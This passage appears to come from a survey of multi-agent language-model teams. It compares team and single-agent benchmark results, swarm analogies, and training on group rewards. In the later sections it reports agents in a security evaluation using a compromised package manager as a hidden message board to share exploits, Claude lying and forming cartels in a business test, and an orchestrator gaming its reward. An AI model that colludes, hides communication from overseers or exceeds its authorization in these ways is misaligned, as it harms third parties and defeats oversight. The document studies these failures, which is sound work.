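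Teams did not consistently help more where the single agent scored lower. The single agent scored 48.9% on AIME, and all six teams did worse, scoring between 4.4% and 36.7%. It scored 68.5% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and all six teams did better. The ranking of the designs also changed between benchmarks. On GAIA, which requires research with tools, Jarvis solved 77 of 165 tasks, the single agent 62 and EvoAgent 60, though each ran only once.

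Fu and colleagues also compared the first answer from one of ChatEval's agents with the team's final answer on 371 arithmetic problems. Discussion had turned 36 right answers into wrong ones and 6 wrong answers into right ones. The team's accuracy on that benchmark was about 85%, so roughly 345 of the first answers were probably right. If so, discussion spoiled about 10% of right answers (c) and corrected about 23% of wrong ones (r), and at those rates it would raise accuracy only for an agent that was right less than about 69% of the time. These rates don't carry over to every task, since ChatEval's accuracy collapsed on AIME even though one agent was right less than half the time there. A ceiling explains why gains should shrink on a given task as the agent gets better at it, but it can't predict which tasks will gain more than others.

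*PACE* (2026) pooled 358 comparisons from other studies between a team and a single answer from one agent. Teams again did slightly worse. They scored about 3 points lower on average and were ahead in 37% of cases. When the single agent could make several attempts, teams trailed by about 5 points. In comparisons that controlled the amount of reasoning, the gap was about 1 point. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents matched or beat five team designs when both had the same number of tokens for reasoning, unless the single agent could no longer make good use of its context. Some of the gains that earlier work credited to teamwork probably came from extra computing.

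### Saving time by sharing the work

A team that is no more accurate than a single agent may still be worth using, because it can finish sooner. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies Amdahl's law, a rule about parallel computers. The law has the same form as the earlier speed-up formula for two cooks sharing a stove. If agents can share 90% of a job, five of them can be at most 3.6 times as fast as one. The limit is 1.7 times if they can share half the job and 1.2 times if they can share a fifth.

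The researchers gave teams of one to five agents 20 small programming tasks and varied how many of the tasks depended on earlier ones. All the agents in a team ran the same model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, the median speed-up over a single agent was 1.36. When the agents chose their own tasks, it was 0.88, so a typical team was slower than one agent. These agents edited the same file at once, overwrote one another's work and started tasks before the code they depended on existed. Their median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4 under fixed assignments. One advantage of letting agents choose was that fast agents could take over work from slow ones.

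Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes a similar result from CooperBench, a test in which two coding agents share a job. The best agents lost nearly half their capability when paired.

Mieczkowski and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, November 2026) also found that, on the most sequential tasks, teams with fixed assignments used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast.

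Amdahl's law has no term for the agents' ability, but coordination can also put a ceiling on how much a team gains from better agents. Suppose that one agent needs 100 minutes for a job, and that two agents can split it evenly but spend 20 minutes coordinating. The pair finishes in 70 minutes. If a better model works four times as fast but coordinates no faster, one agent needs 25 minutes and the pair needs 32.5. The pair is more than twice as fast as before, but it is now slower than a single agent using the same model. If the better model also coordinated four times as fast, the pair would still take 30% less time than one agent.

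### Teams on harder problems

The newest models can still gain a lot from working in teams, which suggests that teams don't stop being useful once models pass some level of ability. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for GPT-6.1 Sol agents on 23 of the hardest problems from a mathematics benchmark. Agents working independently solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and a system that organised the work in phases solved 78%. In that system, some agents looked for alternative approaches and a team checked each promising answer.

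This is compatible with a ceiling effect, because the effect depends on the agent's score on the task at hand. Independent agents failed on about two thirds of these problems, which left plenty of room for improvement. As models improve, users can also give them harder work, so in practice their scores need not get closer to the ceiling.

*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) separates the benefit of organisation from that of extra computing. Its teams learned how to divide roles and pass information from a few dozen practice problems. They averaged 66.7% on five mathematics and physics benchmarks. Working alone, their strongest member scored 48.8%, or 58.7% when given as much computing as the team. Extra computing therefore accounts for about 10 points of the gain and organisation for 8.

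Across eight benchmarks, these teams gained most on tasks where members could tell correct reasoning from incorrect (rank correlation 0.90). In the formula above, recognising a correct answer should raise r, because the team adopts a member's good solution, and lower c, because the team doesn't abandon a good solution it already has. If c were zero, a team would never do worse than one agent, however good that agent was.

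## Where the swarm results carry over to language-model agents and where they do not

The studies that compared teams with single agents used models that had already been trained, whereas most of the swarm studies followed controllers as tuning changed them. The table lists the nine cases.

| Case | What the tuning changed | Group tested | Follows one lineage? | Group score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
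| Scent-followers | A network, tuned alone | 1,024 copies | Yes | Average scent collected | Decline in the representative run |
| Hens, quail and foraging robots | Birds or controllers, selected on their own or their group's results | Cagemates or teams of ten | Yes | Survival and eggs, weight, or tokens delivered | Missed gain for quail caged with strangers, none for identical robots |
| Gathering robots | A network, tuned on a simulated group score | 20 copies on real robots | Yes | Share of robots on one circle | Real score fell while the simulated one rose |
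| Specialist robots | Controllers for two roles, tuned separately or together | Teams of 2 to 20 | Yes | Objects delivered, or brightness reached | Improvement |
| Reasoning models | Success on a single attempt | Up to 256 copies that never meet | Yes | Whether any copy is right | Decline |
| Information-sharing copies | Nothing (eight models compared) | Ten copies | No | Tasks finished | No clear link with capability |
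| Shared resource | One number per agent, no weights | Seven agents on small models | No | Rounds without overload | Worse when scarce, better when plentiful |
| Successive Claude models | Unknown (separate products) | 3 to 80 copies | No | Correct votes, truces, merged changes | Mostly improvement |
| One agent per user | Nothing (up to five models compared) | Up to 16 agents | No | Value of finished work | Team shortfall |

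The group score fell during individual tuning in two cases, the scent-followers and the reasoning models. The gathering robots also got worse, but their algorithm had tuned them on a group score.

None of the studies of interacting language-model agents discussed here tested groups of copies of one model at successive points while it was being tuned on an individual benchmark. The closest is the comparison of small open models at three stages of training, which found less cooperation after tuning but has no individual scores for comparison. Applying the swarm result to language-model agents therefore relies on reasoning about how the two kinds of system work, not on a direct test.

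### What carries over

Tuning an agent alone does not select for good behavior around other agents, because they never affect its score. In *How swarm size during evolution impacts the behavior, generalizability, and brain complexity*, Fischer, Mostaghim and Albantakis (2018) evolved simulated creatures that earned a point for passing through a narrow gate between two rooms and lost 0.075 points for each time step in which they shared a square with another creature. Each creature had one sensor for walls and one for other creatures. Some evolved alone, and others in swarms of 18, 36, 54 or 72 copies.

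The creatures that evolved alone reached the highest scores, but their scores fell when they were placed among copies of themselves. When the second sensor detected another creature ahead, they drove on, while creatures that evolved in swarms tended to turn. That sensor had never detected anything during 10,000 generations of solitary trials, so selection had never acted on how the creatures responded to it.

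Fischer and colleagues tested only the final generation in a group, so their result shows a missed gain. The evidence for this missed gain is strong, with 30 evolutions for each swarm size. The same problem could affect a coding agent trained alone in a repository. While it works alone, the agent can safely assume that a file it read a minute ago hasn't changed, but that assumption becomes unsafe when other agents edit the file too.

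The tendency of copies to act alike also carries over. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of agents guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't talk to each other and were told only whether their total was too high or too low. If ten copies are all told "too low" and each adds 5, the total rises by 50 and probably overshoots. They do better if they respond differently. In 7,150 preliminary runs with GPT-4.1, raising the temperature (a setting that makes a model's output more random) from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%.

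Agents with the same individual score can also produce different group results. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used the naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. In this game, two randomly chosen agents meet and each picks one of two words. Both gain if the words match and lose a smaller amount if they don't. Single copies of four models had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen or Phi copies settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o or Llama copies settled on "his".

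All of this supports Takata and colleagues' weaker claim, that individual performance doesn't determine group performance. It gives no reason to expect that further tuning will usually lower the group score.

### 82 weights and billions

A language model has far more parameters than a scent-follower, so it can change in far more ways without changing its benchmark score. That alone should make drift a greater danger, but the training method reduces that danger. Unlike CMA-ES, GRPO makes no adjustment when every attempt at a problem scores the same, and many training recipes penalise a model for moving far from an earlier version of itself.

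Side effects of deliberate changes are a more plausible source of harm, because the same weights serve many tasks. The lost solutions in the reasoning models are an example. But side effects can also be good. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot, reinforcement learning on image tasks raised the model's score on a text-only test of graduate-level science from 84.3% to 86.4%. A large model might likewise get better at working with others as it gets better at working alone, but an 82-weight network has little capacity for such improvement.

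Reinforcement learning can also remove the protection that identical robots had in the foraging experiments, where harm to a teammate lowered a controller's score. Suppose two copies of a language model play a game in which each earns 3 points if both cooperate. If only one betrays the other, it earns 5 and its partner earns 0. The pair's total falls from 6 to 5, which would lower the controller's score in the robot experiments. But if the developer rewards each copy for its own points, training reinforces the betrayal and discourages the cooperation. Because the copies share weights, the model becomes more likely to betray, and later pairs earn less. Rewarding both copies with the pair's total would restore the protection.

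### Scent trails and language

Language-model agents can withhold information or mislead each other, which a scent-follower can't do because it lays its trail automatically. They can also agree on who does what, which scent doesn't allow. Groups of language-model agents can therefore do better or worse than scent-following swarms.

Some experiments with language models hardly use the models' ability to communicate. Johnson's seven agents each read a string of digits, such as "3,1,2,4,", showing the number of recent requests, and the model's predictions of the next digit set the chance that the agent would make a request. The agents exchanged no messages, so they resemble the scent-followers more than agents that share a forum, and their overloads are weak evidence about groups that can talk.

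Language can also spread bad ideas. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson describes how OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents used filenames in a compromised package manager as a hidden message board and used exploits that other agents had posted there. This sharing made the group more capable at something nobody wanted it to do. One agent gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. Anderson cautions that only agents already looking for ways to cheat were likely to find the board, so it's unclear how much they corrupted one another.

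### Telling agents about one another

Unlike an 82-weight network, a language model can be told in its prompt that other agents are present, so a developer may be able to correct a group's behaviour without retraining any of the models.

Riedl's main experiments tested this with groups of ten. Some agents got only the rules of the guessing game, some also got a persona with a job and personality, and some got a persona and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Personas alone gave the agents stable differences in how they guessed. When agents had both a persona and the instruction, these differences also complemented one another in reaching the target. Riedl checked this against shuffled data, in which any apparent coordination would be accidental. The experiments measured coordination and don't show that such a group would beat a single agent.

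Some of the more worrying group results come from agents that lack information about their group. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen that includes one of the naming-game researchers, notes that the agents in that game never learn that they belong to a group. They see only their own recent meetings. Agents that knew the population's size might choose differently.

### Examples of human cooperation

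Scent-followers start from nearly random weights and have to discover habits like sharing by trial and error. Language models have already been trained on a vast record of people taking turns, dividing up work and reviewing each other's code, which should make their groups more robust than a swarm of scent-followers.

But the same record contains price-fixing and sabotage, and later training can bring out either kind of behaviour. Anderson reports that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8. This is stronger evidence about tuning than a comparison of unrelated models, because Anthropic identified the training it had removed.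 But the case concerns conduct among competitors and includes no score for the group as a whole.

### Roles, memory and permissions

Two scent-followers with the same weights differ only in what they have sensed. Two copies of a language model can also have different instructions, files and permissions, which makes it easier for them to act differently. But this also means that a group test result holds only for the arrangement tested.

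*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that teams of coding agents beat a solo agent under both light and heavy guidance, with a larger lead under heavy guidance. Some teams took 3.5 to 3.8 times as long as the solo agent. The improvement from guidance required no change to the model's weights.

Han's experiments cover failures in how information reaches a group's members, which reports the group accepts, how it maintains a shared record and how it acts on that record. A developer can change any of these without retraining. A decline in group performance under one arrangement might therefore disappear under another, and a model that did well in a supervised team might do badly once every copy can edit everything.

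### Users with conflicting aims

The scent-followers' group score is an average over agents with the same goal. When users have separate goals, as in the study by Paliskara and colleagues, the total can rise while some users do worse, so whether the group has declined depends on how much weight each user gets.

A swarm's designer owns every robot and can accept a loss for one if the swarm gains. A company that sells agents to rival customers can less easily accept such a loss, and an agent that serves its own user better may do so at another user's expense. In two of the environments, the researchers also ran a solo control, in which one agent served one user with no competition for the resource. Such a control can separate the difficulty of the job from the effect of other users, which a group total alone can't do.

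### Group size

Group size can matter both during tuning and in use. In Fischer's experiment, final scores fell as swarms grew, because crowding made collisions harder to avoid. Creatures that evolved in swarms of 36 did best across all the sizes tested, followed by those from swarms of 18, although the difference between the two wasn't significant. Creatures from swarms of 36 also did about as well in swarms of 18, 54 and 72 as the creatures that had evolved at those sizes.

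That is encouraging for a developer who can't train with the full group. But 36 to 72 is only a doubling, while 16 scent-followers to 1,024 would be a 64-fold increase.

The naming-game study by Flint and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) varied the population size while keeping the model the same, and found that larger populations were more likely to settle on one particular word. When copies of GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% over four increasing population sizes. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

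The preference could also reverse as the group grew. A single Llama copy preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A developer who tested only up to five copies would have missed this reversal.

Chance explains much of the difference between small and large populations. In a small one, a few early matches can carry everyone to either word. In a large one, such accidents average out, and the result depends on how copies respond to a mixed record of past meetings. Flint's team describes this limit with the equation

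dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

where xₖ is the fraction of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term removes agents that leave memory k, and the second adds those that arrive at it.

The researchers got these probabilities by giving a model every possible memory and recording how likely it was to choose each word. After checking the method against real runs, they used the probabilities to simulate populations too large to run directly. So testing one copy at a time can predict what a large group will do if the tests cover the situations that the group creates, which takes more than asking a copy with no memory which word it prefers.

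This approach soon becomes impractical. With two words, each meeting has four possible pairs of choices, so a memory of five meetings has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible states. With ten words, there are 100⁵, or ten billion. Agents that remember whole conversations have far more possible memories.

Most of these results aren't declines, even in the loose sense, because the groups did agree and either word was an equally good choice. The exceptions came from Llama groups choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". Beyond a certain size, these groups agreed less often, so adding copies lowered the group score.

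Riedl's guessing game also became harder as groups grew. Across groups of 3 to 15, each extra member cut the odds of success by about 8% on average. If that rate were constant, the odds for fifteen agents would be about 37% of those for three. But the decline wasn't perfectly steady. Groups of ten seemed to have the most difficulty, so Riedl used that size for the main experiments.

### Training on the group's result

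Developers of language models have begun to tune agents on their group's score, as van Diggelen and colleagues did with their mixed swarm.

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted this shift. At the time, Anthropic's research tool relied on long prompts that fixed the number of subagents and their roles. Epoch AI compared such prompts with "let's think step by step", an instruction that became unnecessary once developers trained models to reason. It expected models to learn, also through training, when to launch other agents and how to divide the work.

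About six months later, Moonshot described such a system for Kimi K2.5. A main agent, the orchestrator, learns to split a task among subagents, which are fixed earlier versions of the model. Its reward is

r = λ₁ r(parallel) + λ₂ r(finish) + r(result)

The last term scores the final result. The first rewards the orchestrator for launching subagents, because otherwise it tended to do everything alone. This created a Goodhart problem, since the orchestrator could get the reward by launching subagents with nothing useful to do. Moonshot therefore added the second term, which rewards finished subtasks, and gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training.

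On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% alone and 78.4% with subagents. But a single agent that discarded its history when its context filled up scored 74.9%, so most of the gain from subagents may come from keeping each agent's context short. On WideSearch, a test of broad information gathering, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent.

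These figures compare the trained model with and without subagents, so they don't isolate what the group training added. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that Moonshot hasn't published the full algorithm, so outsiders would find the effect of the group training hard to check. Moonshot still uses the method, and Kimi's *Agent Swarm* page offers a K3 version that directs up to 300 subagents.

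In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a clearer before-and-after comparison. They trained Ling-3-Flash, an open model with 124 billion parameters, as both the main agent and the subagents. The table shows its accuracy on BrowseComp.

| | One agent | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| After training | 66.5% | 73.5% |

Subagents made almost no difference before training but added 7 points afterwards. The model also improved by 7.5 points when working alone, so in this case tuning for the group did not harm the individual's performance.

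Nearly all of the gain came before the model had any reward for the group's result. Training on examples had already brought the version with subagents to 72.5%. The researchers then tried three kinds of reinforcement learning from that point:

| Further training | Accuracy | Steps on the longest path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 403 |
| Main agent only | 70.4% | 422 |
| All agents, same credit for the team's result | 71.0% | 323 |
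| All agents, credit adjusted for each report | 73.5% | 244 |

Giving every agent the same credit left accuracy slightly below the starting point. The problem is that shared credit rewards a misleading report when the team succeeds anyway and penalizes a useful one when the team fails. Mixed teams of foraging robots had the same problem under team selection.

In the last version, another model judges each report. If A is the team's result compared with other attempts at the same question, the subagent receives

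- the larger of A and 0 if its report was helpful
- A if its report was neutral
- the smaller of A and 0 if its report was harmful.

So a helpful subagent isn't blamed when its team fails, and a harmful one isn't credited when its team succeeds. This takes less computing than rerunning the team without each member, which the difference reward can require. But the judge needs to see the correct answer, so the method only works for questions whose answers the developer already knows.

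The differences in accuracy among the four versions may be due to chance. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so a score near 73% has a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way, and each version appears to come from one training run. The drop in steps is more convincing because it is large. Wu and colleagues didn't reward shorter paths, and they suggest the number of steps may have fallen because better reports saved the main agent from repeating searches.

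Changing a team without changing the model's weights has had less success. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) used evolutionary search to improve either one agent or a team on simulated household tasks. Even when the team could use two to three times as much computing, the team and the single agent each solved 99 of 134 test tasks.

Training agents as a group also brings risks. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes training agents to work under an orchestrator helped cause the deference seen in the Hugging Face attack. Agents that readily take on work from others are useful in an authorized team but may join an unauthorized one just as readily.

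### How little testing covers groups

Developers publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, with most major releases. In August 2026, Anderson found only two kinds of group test in system cards. These were some basic tests of multi-agent ability in Anthropic's card for Opus 5, and Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents compete. Developers may test groups more often in private, and Anthropic published its group experiments separately, but customers comparing system cards will mostly find scores for single agents.
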